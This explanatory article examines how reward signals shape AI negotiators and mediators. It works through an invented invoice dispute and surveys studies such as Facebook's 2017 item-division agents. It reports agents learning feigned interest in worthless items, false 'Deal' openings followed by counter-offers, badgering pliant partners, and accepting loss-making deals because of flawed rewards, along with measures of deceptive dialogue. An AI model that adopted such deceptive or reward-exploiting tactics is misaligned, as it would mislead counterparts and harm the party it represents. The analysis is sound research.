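# Rewarding AI negotiators and mediators for reaching agreement

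## Deals, walk-aways and training signals

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for terms they will all accept. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can act as negotiators or mediators. An AI negotiator bargains for one side, for example by selling cars for a dealer or haggling over a contract for a supplier. An AI mediator works between two sides without representing either.

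Developers often train or test AI negotiators and mediators on whether the talks end in a deal. An agreement reward is a training signal given to an agent for reaching a deal, whatever the terms. The problem is easy to see for a negotiator, since a seller can close every sale by giving everything away. It is less obvious for a mediator, which has no price of its own to defend and whose job is to help people settle. But if one party gives way more easily than the other, seeking concessions from that party may be the quickest way to a deal, and an agent rewarded only for deals has no reason to choose a slower one. Whether training would produce this behaviour depends partly on exactly what the signal rewards, and researchers use several signals that look alike.

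Negotiators and mediators differ in what they can do as well as in whom they serve. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Tabacof and Joglekar trained models as sellers in contract talks over seven to ten terms. The seller knows how much each term matters to its own side but not to the buyer. It can accept an offer or make a new one, while a mediator can do neither. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), Hale and Gratch describe a common view that mediators should stay neutral, impose no solution, and help the parties reach one voluntarily.

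In one experiment, a buyer and a seller argued by chat over a basketball jersey that the buyer believed was the wrong one, and over the bad reviews they had posted about each other. People recruited online played the seller, and a language model played the buyer. In some disputes, a second model watched the conversation and rated from one to ten whether a mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message. In others a person mediated, and in the rest nobody did. Only the buyer and the seller could propose terms, accept them or walk out. The mediator could only send messages, but it could see how much each side cared about each issue, and so where each might yield.

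A concession is a party's move from its last position towards the other side's. A mediator applies pressure when it sends a message meant to make one party concede.

### An unpaid invoice

In an invented example, a contractor bills a homeowner $1,000 and the homeowner disputes the bill. The contractor now demands $900, and the homeowner offers $300. If they do not settle, they will go to court, where the expected award is $550 and each side would spend $50 on the case.

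A party's walk-away value is what it ends up with if there is no deal. In court, the contractor would collect $550, spend $50 and keep $500, while the homeowner would pay $550 plus $50, or $600 in all. Any settlement from $500 to $600 leaves neither worse off than going to court, and that range is the zone of agreement. A party's gain is the value of the deal to it minus its walk-away value, which is negative if the deal is worse than walking away. At a settlement of *p* dollars, the contractor gains *p* − 500 and the homeowner gains 600 − *p*.

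| Outcome (illustration) | Contractor's gain | Homeowner's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at $450 | −$50 | $150 | $100 |
| Settle at $520 | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| Settle at $550 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Settle at $600 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| No deal, go to court | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The sum is $100 at every price because the two of them save $100 by staying out of court, and the price only affects how they split that saving.

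Neither opening position lies in the zone. The contractor has to come down by at least $300 to reach it, and the homeowner has to go up by at least $200. Settling at $600, halfway between the openings, gives the contractor the whole saving, even though it sounds fair. A settlement at $450 still counts as a deal, although the contractor would have done better in court. People sign such deals because they misjudge the court, get tired or give in.

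Some disputes have no zone of possible agreement. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the zone for a sale as the range of prices from *s*, the least the seller will take, to *b*, the most the buyer will pay. If *b* is less than *s*, every price leaves at least one side worse off than walking away, so the right outcome is no deal. The paper sets up its bargaining simulator so that about 35% of scenarios have no zone. Neither side can see the other's limit, so a negotiator may be unable to tell a missing zone from a stubborn opponent.

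### How an agent learns from finished talks

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and score. The model is the policy: given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each message it might send next. One negotiation, from the opening message to the deal or the breakdown, is an episode. At the end of the episode the agent receives a number, the reward. An update then changes the model's parameters so that the messages it sent in high-scoring episodes become likelier and those it sent in low-scoring episodes become rarer. In its simplest form the update is

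θ ← θ + α · (*r* − μ) · ∇ log π(message | conversation so far)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α is a small step size, *r* is the episode's reward, μ is the average reward of past episodes, and the last factor is the direction in which to move θ to make that message more probable. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained some of the earliest negotiating agents of this type, which learned among other things to feign interest in items they did not want. Their version also gave more credit to words near the end of the dialogue. Nobody tells the agent which message won the deal. If an episode scores 8 when the average is 5, everything the agent said in it becomes a little likelier, small talk included, and only over thousands of episodes do the messages that really matter pull ahead.

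Newer work often uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which replaces the running average with a comparison inside a small group. Bergemann and colleagues ran each scenario eight times and scored each run against the whole group of eight. If all eight runs of the invoice dispute ended in settlements, at eight different prices, a reward given only for reaching a deal would be the same for all eight, and the model would learn nothing from them. It would learn only from groups in which some runs reached a deal and others did not.

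The policy does not have to write the messages itself. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to choose a strategy at each turn, such as proposing a counter-price, and used a large model, which they did not train, to put it into words. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) built a mediator the same way in *ProMediConv*, with eleven strategies that include asking one party to take the other's perspective. Training such a system makes a kind of move more likely, such as an appeal to one party's sympathy, while a separate model chooses the wording.

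Thousands of episodes with real people would be slow and expensive, so a model, called a simulated party, plays the other side. In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. Lewis and colleagues kept their copy fixed, because when they updated both, the pair's messages drifted away from human language. Tabacof and Joglekar used two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, as buyers and updated neither.

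Training an AI mediator requires at least two simulated parties. Wei and colleagues gave each party an identity, a situation and a list of claims from a collection of 972 published Chinese mediation cases, and had another model decide who should speak next. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) presents AgentMediation, a framework that also simulates mediations between models, starting from real disputes.

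An agent trained this way learns what works on the simulated parties it meets, and these differ a good deal in how hard they bargain. When Bergemann and colleagues had five commercial models bargain with one another, the average buyer's share of the available gain ranged from 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47% for OpenAI's o3. A mediator that practised on a homeowner played by Gemini 2.5 Flash would form a different estimate of how much homeowners concede than one that practised on o3.

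### Four signals that are easy to confuse

The reward *r* at the end of an episode can record four rather different things. The plainest is whether there was a deal:

*r* = 1 if the parties agree, 0 if they do not

Of the four, only this is a pure agreement reward. In the invoice example, it gives 1 for each of $450, $550 and $600. Its average over many negotiations is the agreement rate, the share that end in a deal. Bergemann and colleagues compute that rate, including agreements that leave a party worse off. Like Tabacof and Joglekar, they use it to measure performance but train on something else.

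What most negotiators train on is their own score, with a fixed number for failure:

*r* = *u* if the parties agree, *n* if they do not

Here *u* measures how good the terms are for the agent's own side, and *n* is the reward the agent gets when talks fail. Researchers choose *n* and don't have to match it to the agent's walk-away value, but a mismatch changes which offers the agent learns to accept. For Tabacof and Joglekar's seller, *u* runs from 0 for the worst contract on offer to 1 for the best, and *n* is −0.3, with small deductions for garbled messages and long talks. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the seller's *u* is its profit as a fraction of the profit at list price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the buyer's *u* rises as the agreed price gets closer to the seller's cost. Both agents get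 0 for no deal.

In the game that Lewis and colleagues devised, two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), an agent that gets half the total value earns 1, and one that gets everything earns 2. The model's instructions in *IB-RL* (2026) say that only its own points count, not the pair's total welfare, and that a moderate deal is better than no deal, which scores zero.

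A training signal based on a negotiator's own score can still reward agreement itself. In Tabacof and Joglekar's setup, a seller that accepts the worst contract on offer scores 0, while one that fails to agree scores −0.3, so the seller gains 0.3 just for reaching a deal. A no-deal reward of zero can have a similar effect when a bad deal cannot score below zero, which Bergemann and colleagues give as the reason their models drifted towards closing.

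The two signals can also move in opposite directions. When Deng and colleagues rewarded a buyer for a good price, its price score, which counts failed talks as zero, rose from 0.23 to 0.34, while the agreement rate fell from 66% to 61%. They had expected this because sellers become less willing to agree as a buyer pushes harder. They also chose not to count a deal by itself as success in bargaining.

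Mediation seldom produces a score that a program can read off, and this is where the judge model comes in, a language model that reads the dialogue and grades it:

*r* = average of *M*(judge's answer) over several samples

*M* is a table that assigns a number to each permitted answer. In Wei and colleagues' work, the judge can answer that the situation has worsened, stayed the same, improved or been "explicitly resolved". Because a model may answer differently each time, they ask the question several times and average the scores. They follow the method of Deng and colleagues, who used a similar four-step scale for emotional-support conversations, from −1 if the person felt worse to 1 if the problem was solved, and deducted 0.1 for each turn that did not solve it.

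A judge's verdict can reward more than a deal, since it can credit progress in talks that have not yet settled anything. But if the judge gives its top mark to resolved disputes and treats a signed settlement as proof of resolution, the top mark is a reward for agreement. The contractor who signs at $450 would then count as having resolved the dispute.

The last signal measures how well both sides did:

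*r* = contractor's gain + homeowner's gain if the parties agree, 0 if they do not

Joint points seem a natural aim for a mediator, and in disputes over several issues they reflect the terms of the deal. Hale and Gratch had each disputant spread 100 points over the issues and defined joint points as the sum of what the two sides achieved. A refund was worth 57 points to the buyer, and avoiding it was worth about 39 to the seller on average. Removing the buyer's bad review was worth about 30 to the seller, and leaving it up was worth 14 to the buyer. On those two issues, a refund in return for removing the review gives the pair about 87 points, while no refund and a review that stays up gives them about 53. A mediator rewarded for joint points would have a reason to steer towards the first outcome.

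The invoice has only one issue, money, so the sum of gains is $100 at every price and $0 without a deal. It therefore ranks outcomes exactly as the deal-or-no-deal signal does. Even with several issues, a similar bias toward deals can remain if the reward scores failure too low. Hale and Gratch scored a walk-out as zero for both sides, although a buyer who walks out presumably keeps the bad review up, which is worth 14 points on the same scale.

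They also paid their human mediators a bonus that depended on how much of the possible joint gain the parties realised. The bonus ranged from $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties reached an agreement and was zero if either walked away, so any deal earned at least half the maximum.

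## Facebook's 2017 negotiation agents and feigned interest

An agent trained on its own score can pick up tactics that its developers never asked for. In an early example from 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's research laboratory built agents that negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls. Some of the agents asked for items that were worth nothing to them and gave the items up later, as if making a concession. The example bears only indirectly on agreement rewards, because these agents were not rewarded for agreement itself.

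### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items. Each has private point values for a book, a hat and a ball, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. No item is worthless to both, and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. They chat in ordinary English. When one of them marks the talks as finished, each separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items it gets; otherwise both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero.

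Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues of people playing the game on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, paying workers 15 cents a dialogue and 5 cents extra for a maximum score. The players agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues, usually after six or seven turns. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these dialogues word by word, given one player's values. The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it compromised too readily.

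### Training and planning for points

They improved on the imitator in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the imitator as the partner. Each word that the learner wrote received this credit:

*R*(word *t*) = γ^(*T* − *t*) · (*r* − μ), with γ = 0.95

Here *r* is the learner's own score out of 10, μ is again the running average and *T* is the length of the dialogue in words. This is REINFORCE, the simple update from the previous section, applied word by word. The last word gets full credit. A word ten places earlier gets about 60% of it, and a word fifty places earlier, roughly the length of a whole human dialogue, gets about 8%. An opening bluff therefore gets little credit for the deal it helped to win.

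Freezing the partner did not by itself keep the learner's English intact, so after every four reinforcement updates the researchers made one ordinary update on the human dialogues, which brought its language back closer to the way people write. Training took only 4,086 simulated conversations.

The other improvement, dialogue rollouts, works during the conversation and needs no further training. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines. It can do this because the network learned to predict both players' words. It scores each simulated ending by the points it would earn, scaled down by the chance that the two sides would enter different deals, and sends the candidate with the highest average score.

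Rollouts change what the agent says because an imitator picks probable messages, and good bargaining moves are often improbable. There are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a counter-offer, so acceptance tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer. An imitator also rarely bluffs, because the workers were generally honest, but an agent that compares messages by points can still choose a bluff.

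### Results against the imitator and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested the plain imitator, then with each improvement separately, and with both together. Each pair of scores in the table lists the agent's average first and its partner's second. Agreement means that both sides entered the same division.

| Agent | Score against the imitator, failures counted | Agreement with the imitator | Score against people, failures counted | Score against people, deals only | Agreement with people |
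|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

Against the frozen imitator, the agent with both improvements took far more points and closed more deals, but it closed far fewer deals with people. Its deals with people averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitator, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its average over all talks was 4.6, just below the imitator's 4.7. It would have needed a deal in about 59% of its talks to match the imitator's average. Its harder bargaining also left its human partners with an average of 4.2 points, down from 5.8 with the imitator.

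Lewis and colleagues conclude that planning for points also beat imitation in negotiations with people, and on some measures it did. The combined agent outscored its human partners. Its deals were also more efficient than the imitator's. In 82.4% of them, no other division could have raised one side's score without lowering the other's, compared with 66.2% for the imitator. But when failed negotiations are included, only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning outscored the imitator. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score to 4.3.

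The researchers attributed the failures largely to aggressive tactics. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked well on the frozen partner. People, who were told they were talking to other people, often left instead. A failed negotiation earned them zero points, so almost any deal would have been better, but many still chose to leave rather than give in. The training reward was also zero for failure, but the frozen partner gave in so readily that the agent seldom got zero for being stubborn.

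### Asking for worthless books

The printed example of feigned interest involves four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, which had both improvements, and the other items were worth nothing to it. A book was worth 1 point to the person, a hat 2 and the ball 2.

The agent opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball would give them nothing, although it was worth two points to them. The agent then asked for just the hats and left the person the rest. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 points and the person 6.

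Both of the agent's proposals were worth 10 points to it because the books had no value to it, but dropping four books at once looks like a big concession. If the agent had asked only for the hats from the start, the person might have accepted immediately, or might have treated the request as an opening bid and held out for one hat, which would have left the agent with 5 points. The final division has the highest combined score available, 16 points, so the feint did not lower the total and could only have affected who got the second hat.

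The tactic requires more than one issue to negotiate. In the invented invoice dispute, money is the only thing at stake, so the contractor has no worthless item to demand and then drop.

Lewis and colleagues call this deceit, and write that their agents learned it "without any explicit human design". The word calls for caution, because the agent never claimed to value the books and nothing in its offer was false. People also open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get, and an agent that starts by asking for nearly everything will sometimes ask for things it has no use for. But the feint works by giving the partner a false idea of what the agent wants, and the partner's agreement may depend on that idea.

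Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of the tactic and show an example, but they give no rate. The paper is good evidence that trained agents can bargain this way, but it does not establish how often they do or how much of the habit came from the reward. To find out whether training made the tactic more common, someone would have to count how often each trained agent asks for an item worth nothing to it and later gives it up, then compare that with the counts for the imitator and the human players.

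The combined agent would also begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. The researchers trace this tactic to the training data. In human dialogues, such messages usually come at the end and rarely lead to more bargaining, so a simulated partner is likely to end the dialogue when it sees one. In one printed dialogue, the agent asked for the only hat and the only book, and the person refused. The agent repeated its demand, saying "Ok. I will take the book and one hat", and got 10 points.

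An agreement reward would affect feigned interest and opening with "Deal" differently. The agent would earn the same reward with one hat or two, so it would have no reason to feign interest to protect the second hat unless the mock concession made the partner more likely to agree. Opening with "Deal" would be rewarded directly, at least against a simulated partner, because it brings the talks to a close. Lewis and colleagues did not train their agents with an agreement reward, so their results cannot show whether either tactic would appear under one.

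### Later agents on the same task

Other researchers kept using the books, hats and balls, and some looked more closely at the partner that gives in. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, kept the same reward, but their agent picks a code at each turn instead of choosing every word separately, as in the 2017 training. The code has ten symbols with twenty possible values each, and a separate part of the network turns it into a sentence. The network learns both steps from human dialogues. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the choice of code, so the agent can change its strategy without making its English worse.

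They compared this agent with one trained word by word. Against the simulated partner, the word-by-word agent scored slightly higher (7.61 to 7.27) and reached agreement about as often (86% to 87%). But it used only five different messages across all 200 test scenarios, while the other agent used 202. The word-by-word agent had learned to keep asking for the hat and the ball, because the simulated partner would eventually agree. In one dialogue it sent "I need the hat and ball" three times. The hat was worth 6 of the partner's 10 points, and the partner objected twice before agreeing. The agent scored 10 and the partner 4.

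The agent with five messages had the better scores, but Zhao and colleagues found the problem by counting messages. They did not test either agent on people in this game. In the four dialogues they print, the agents never ask for an item worth nothing to them.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to fix the 2017 training in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023). They blamed the human data, in which about 80% of dialogues end in agreement, so a partner trained to imitate them agrees to almost anything. In their example, an agent asks for three balls and the only hat. The imitator accepts, although the hat is worth 7 points to it, and is left with two books that are worth nothing to it. It scores zero, the same as if it had walked away. When two of the trained agents negotiated with each other, neither would give way, and they talked until they ran out of turns.

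Chawla and colleagues varied the agent's reward and its practice partner. One reward was the agent's own points, as before. The other, which they called fair, was its own points minus three quarters of the gap between the two scores. Under the fair reward, a deal that splits the points 8 to 0 in the agent's favour is worth 2 to the agent, and a 5 to 5 deal is worth 5. There were three practice partners: the usual imitator, an agent trained on its own points, and an agent trained on the fair reward. If a conversation reached 20 utterances, both sides got zero, so an agent that was stubborn with a stubborn partner could now end up with nothing.

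Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with about 100 people, with these average scores:

| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
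| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The first three agents had the same reward and differed only in their practice partners. The one that practised with a selfish partner failed to reach a deal with people about half as often as the one that practised with the imitator. People also scored more against it than against any of the other five agents. Chawla and colleagues think it learned to give way because holding out against a partner that also held out earned it nothing. When it reached a deal, it scored slightly less than the standard agent (6.54 points against 6.96), but it made up for this by reaching more deals.

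The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that practising against a hard partner earns an agent more. The evidence is stronger for the differences in people's scores and in failed talks. These differences suggest that the behaviour Lewis and colleagues saw came as much from the practice partner as from the reward. A mediator that practised on simulated parties of the same kind could go wrong in the same way.

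Rewarding an agent for its partner's result can also lead to more agreements with people. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) found this in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, using a different game in which the two sides negotiated contract clauses. Agents trained on their own points reached agreement with people in 72% to 74% of talks, compared with 87% to 93% for agents whose full reward depended on the deal being good for both sides.

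Chawla and colleagues also found that the two sides entered deals that did not match in nearly 30% of their conversations with people. They attributed most of these mismatches to mistakes by the model or the person, and corrected them by hand. Lewis and colleagues counted any mismatch as a failure to agree, so some of the failures in their results may be such mistakes rather than people walking out. That could help explain why their agent trained by reinforcement learning failed with people in 32.7% of talks, while an equivalent agent in the 2023 study failed in 19.8%. The two studies also used different participants, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

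On a close reading, two of the sample conversations do not show feigned interest, though they appear to. In one, the agent trained against the imitator first asked for the hats and the books, which together were worth all 10 points to it. This would have left the person with the balls, worth 6 points to them. The person wanted the books. The agent then asked for the books and the balls, although the balls were worth nothing to it. This would have left the person with only the hats, which were worth nothing to them, and the person walked away. The agent had replaced a demand that suited both sides fairly well with one that was worse for both.

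In the other dialogue, the agent that practised on a selfish partner asked for a book that was worth nothing to it and 4 points to the person. It soon dropped the book, and the person added a ball to an offer of all the hats, as might happen after a successful feint. But the agent refused that offer and then asked for all the hats and at least one ball, which the person had just offered. It ended with 9 points and the person with 7. Because the agent asked for what it had just turned down, it may not have been following a plan when it asked for the book. Neither dialogue shows that the agent was bluffing, and the same doubt applies to the 2017 example.

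### Measuring deception since 2025

Large language models have since taken over from the small networks of 2017, and researchers now put numbers on deception, though not on feigned interest in particular. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, included the item-division game among four tasks and had models play both sides. Their main measure, belief misalignment, asks how much further from the truth the listener ends up:

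misalignment = (‖φ − *b*_end‖ − ‖φ − *b*_start‖) / *n*

Here φ is the list of true facts, *b*_start and *b*_end are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, *n* is the number of messages the speaker sent, and the bars add up the differences over all the facts. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue. This measure improves on a lie count because an offer can raise the score without containing a false statement. To check the measure, 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deception. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.79, higher than that of four alternatives.

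The formula can miss feigned interest, though, because it compares only the beginning and the end. Suppose the partner doesn't know at first whether the agent wants the four books. The agent's opening demand convinces the partner that it does, and then the agent gives up all four without complaint. By the end, the partner may have a better idea of what the agent wants than it had at the start, so the formula would count the feint as honest even though it worked.

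In the item game, eight models from 2024 or earlier scored between 0.11 and 0.48 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, with no instruction to deceive. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored highest. The smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.33 before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, and 0.16 after it. The larger version scored 0.31 both times. These Llama scores don't fit Abdulhai and colleagues' statement that instruction-tuned models often mislead more in this game.

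Telling the models to maximise their points at all costs lowered the measure in this game, while telling them to lie raised it sharply. The researchers suspect that most models simply played too badly and too literally to mislead anyone. Of these conversations, 99.8% ended in agreement, far more than when people negotiated with each other in 2017, and the researchers had set up the listener to be naive. The study trained a model by reinforcement learning only on persuading a buyer to view a house, and did so to make it less deceptive, so it does not show what a reward for points teaches a language model in the item game.

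*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of more realistic negotiations between language models, gives some idea of whether lying helps a negotiator. A regression over 3,270 runs relates the difference between the two sides' lie rates to how they divided the gains. In deals over several issues, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share 3.23 percentage points larger. A typical difference, about 0.6 lies per message, was associated with a share a little under 2 points larger. The effect is small, and the regression covers only talks that ended in a deal, so it misses any losses when lying makes the other side walk out. It also uses a single overall lie rate, so it cannot show the effect of feigned interest alone.

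Researchers disagree on whether feigned interest counts as misbehaviour. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) looks for misbehaviour in agents that negotiate and then report back to a user. It counts claims that are untrue or leave out key information, but excludes negotiating tactics it regards as legitimate, including "preference hardening". If that covers asking firmly for something one would happily give up, the 2017 agent's request for the four books would not count.

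## What a failed negotiation is worth in the reward

A negotiator trained on its own score also needs a score for talks that fail. In the game that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, that score was zero, which was accurate because players who did not agree got nothing. In most real disputes, each side still has something if talks fail. The homeowner in the invoice example can still go to court, and the no-deal reward should reflect what that is worth. If the reward is too low, the agent learns to accept deals that are worse than walking away.

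### The worst offer an agent will accept

On the last turn of a negotiation, an agent can accept the other side's offer or let the talks fail. Let *u*(*p*) be its reward for settling at price *p*, and *n* the no-deal reward. Training makes the higher-scoring choice more likely, so a fully trained agent accepts whenever

*u*(*p*) ≥ *n*

If a failed negotiation earns a reward of *n*, an agent maximizing its reward will accept a deal that scores above *n* and reject one that scores below it. If the deal scores exactly *n*, the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. This rule serves the party the agent represents only if *n* equals the score of that party's walk-away value on the same scale.

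Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI negotiator bargains for the homeowner, and its developers score a settlement by the share of the $1,000 bill that the homeowner avoids paying:

*u*(*p*) = (1000 − *p*) / 1000

Going to court would cost the homeowner $600 on average, which scores 0.4. With *n* = 0.4, the agent accepts any price up to $600, the homeowner's true limit. With *n* = 0, it accepts anything below $1,000, including the contractor's current demand of $900, which is $300 more than going to court would cost on average. With a penalty of 0.3 for failing (*n* = −0.3), the limit rises to $1,300, more than the contractor's original bill.

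Earlier in the talks, the agent can refuse an offer and keep negotiating, so it compares the offer with the reward it expects from continuing. Suppose refusing leads to a settlement at $520 half the time and to court the other half. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × *u*(520) + 0.5 × *n*, and the agent accepts any offer that scores at least as much.

| No-deal reward (illustration) | Highest price accepted on the last turn | Highest price accepted earlier, with an even chance of $520 |
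|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (accurate) | $600 | $560 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $760 |
| −0.3 | $1,300 | $910 |

In the last row, the agent would accept the contractor's $900 demand immediately rather than risk failure for a good chance of $520. Because *n* is weighted by the probability that the talks fail, a badly chosen *n* does the most damage against a firm party, where failure is most likely.

A mediator does not accept offers, but the reward for no deal still determines which settlements score better than a breakdown. If the reward is 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal, every settlement scores better than a breakdown, including one at $900.

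Setting *n* at 0.4 is right only for this homeowner. A homeowner with a weaker case would expect to lose more in court and would need a lower *n*. Developers who know each party's walk-away value can avoid adjusting *n* for each dispute by rewarding the gain over that value, which for this homeowner is 600 − *p*. Walking away gains nothing in any dispute, so the right no-deal reward is always zero.

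### Bad deals that score the same as no deal

Bergemann and colleagues use nearly this solution. They trained two open models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to buy and sell goods. The part of the reward that depends on the terms is the agent's share of the available gain. For a buyer with limit *b* facing a seller with limit *s*, it is

(*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*) for a deal within the buyer's limit, and 0 for no deal or a loss-making deal

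In the invoice example, the homeowner's agent would score 0.8 for settling at $520 and 0 for going to court, which is correct. But it would also score 0 for settling at $900. Because the reward clips losses to zero, the agent has no incentive to choose no deal over a bad one. The paper's formal definition of the game assigns a value of minus infinity for a party to any price beyond that party's limit, but the training reward does not.

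The rest of the reward does little to discourage accepting a loss. It gives up to 1.5 points for well-formed moves and consistent bargaining, such as not accepting an offer worse than one the agent has already refused. An agent can earn all 1.5 whether it correctly walks away or accepts a loss. An agent that accepts every final offer therefore scores no lower than one that checks its limit first, unless it has already refused a better offer, in which case it loses 0.25 points. Accepting an offer often earns reward when there is a zone of agreement, and an agent that learns to close deals there loses few or no points by doing the same when there is none.

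The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then were trained with reinforcement learning against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training. Each test included 400 scenarios with no zone of agreement. Against o3-mini, the smaller seller accepted a loss in 4.00% of these scenarios (16 deals) before training, 0.25% (1 deal) after imitation and 6.50% (26 deals) after reinforcement learning. Against GPT-4.1, the figures were 4.00%, 0.50% and 4.00%.

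The larger seller never went above 0.25%, so the reward does not always produce loss-making deals. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the two models may also differ in their original training, so size may not be the reason. Buyers of both sizes rarely accepted a loss at any stage.

Reinforcement learning also brought back deals that the imitation stage had lost. Where a zone of possible agreement existed, the larger seller reached agreement with GPT-4.1 in 97.3% of talks before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the gain in those deals was 39.4% before training, peaked in between and ended at 40.2%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this pattern to the reward. In their account, imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms, and reinforcement learning taught them to close because only a deal could score above zero.

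That account fits the loss-making deals better than the fall in the share of the gain. An agent's average share over all talks where a zone of agreement exists is roughly its agreement rate times its share per deal. After reinforcement learning, the larger seller earned about 40% of the available gain against GPT-4.1. After imitation it earned at most 34%, because it closed fewer than half its talks and sellers' shares did not exceed 68% in any price band. The seller therefore did better by closing more deals on worse terms, and a reward with an accurate no-deal value would also have favoured this.

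The calculation gives the opposite result for the smaller buyer. After imitation, it closed 69.8% of these talks with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the gain per deal, or about 28% over all talks. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal was 20.4%, so it could not have earned more than that even by closing every deal. Training had reduced the buyer's share of the gain, which this part of the reward was meant to increase, and the equal reward for bad deals and no deals cannot explain that. One possible cause is that 1.5 of the 2.5 available points depend on the form and consistency of the moves rather than the price, but the experiment did not test this.

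Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals. Where a zone of agreement exists, removing the floor would have a similar effect. The homeowner's agent would then score −3 for settling at $900 and 0 for court, so it would have a clear reason to refuse. Where there is no zone, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so *b* − *s* is negative, and without the floor a buyer that paid too much would get a positive score. The penalty would therefore have to depend on the loss, *p* − *b*, rather than on a share of the gain.

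### Penalties for failing to agree

The seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained scores less, as noted earlier, for failing to agree than for accepting the worst possible contract. Its full reward is

*r* = (*u* for a deal, or −0.3 for none) − 0.05 × *g* − 0.05 × *h*

where *g* is the fraction of the seller's messages that the program could not read. The length charge, *h*, is zero for the first nine rounds and rises to 1 at the twelfth and last. A seller that talks to the end without a deal therefore scores −0.35 even if all its messages are readable. The charge for long talks looks small, but on the homeowner's scale 0.05 is worth $50, half the width of the zone of agreement.

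In this game the seller has no outside option, so −0.3 does not misstate the value of walking away. But the seller also cannot learn when walking away is the better choice. Each side's instructions mention a reservation value, the point above which any deal is better than none, but the reward does not use it. The researchers' measures do not include deals below that point.

One might expect a penalty like this to make the seller give in. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model and tested each in 1,152 negotiations against two buyers not used in its training. They also trained the smallest model at ten times the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The score in the last column counts each failed negotiation as −0.3 and leaves out the two small charges.

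| Seller (parameters) | Agreement rate, before → after | Own score per deal, before → after | Score over all talks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 93.9% → 90.9% | 0.469 → 0.496 | 0.422 → 0.424 |
| 4.5 billion | 99.7% → 99.7% | 0.431 → 0.455 | 0.429 → 0.453 |
| 12 billion | 100% → 99.8% | 0.525 → 0.590 | 0.525 → 0.588 |
| 31 billion | 100% → 100% | 0.542 → 0.620 | 0.542 → 0.620 |
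| 2.3 billion, ten times the learning rate | 93.9% → 87.6% | 0.469 → 0.582 | 0.422 → 0.473 |

Training raised the sellers' earnings per deal but not the agreement rate. The three larger sellers were already closing almost every deal, so the penalty hardly ever applied to them. When every run in a practice group ends in a deal, the runs differ mainly in their terms, so training improves the terms. At the two largest sizes, the buyers' losses were 88% and 93% of the sellers' gains, so a reward that counted both parties' gains would have improved little.

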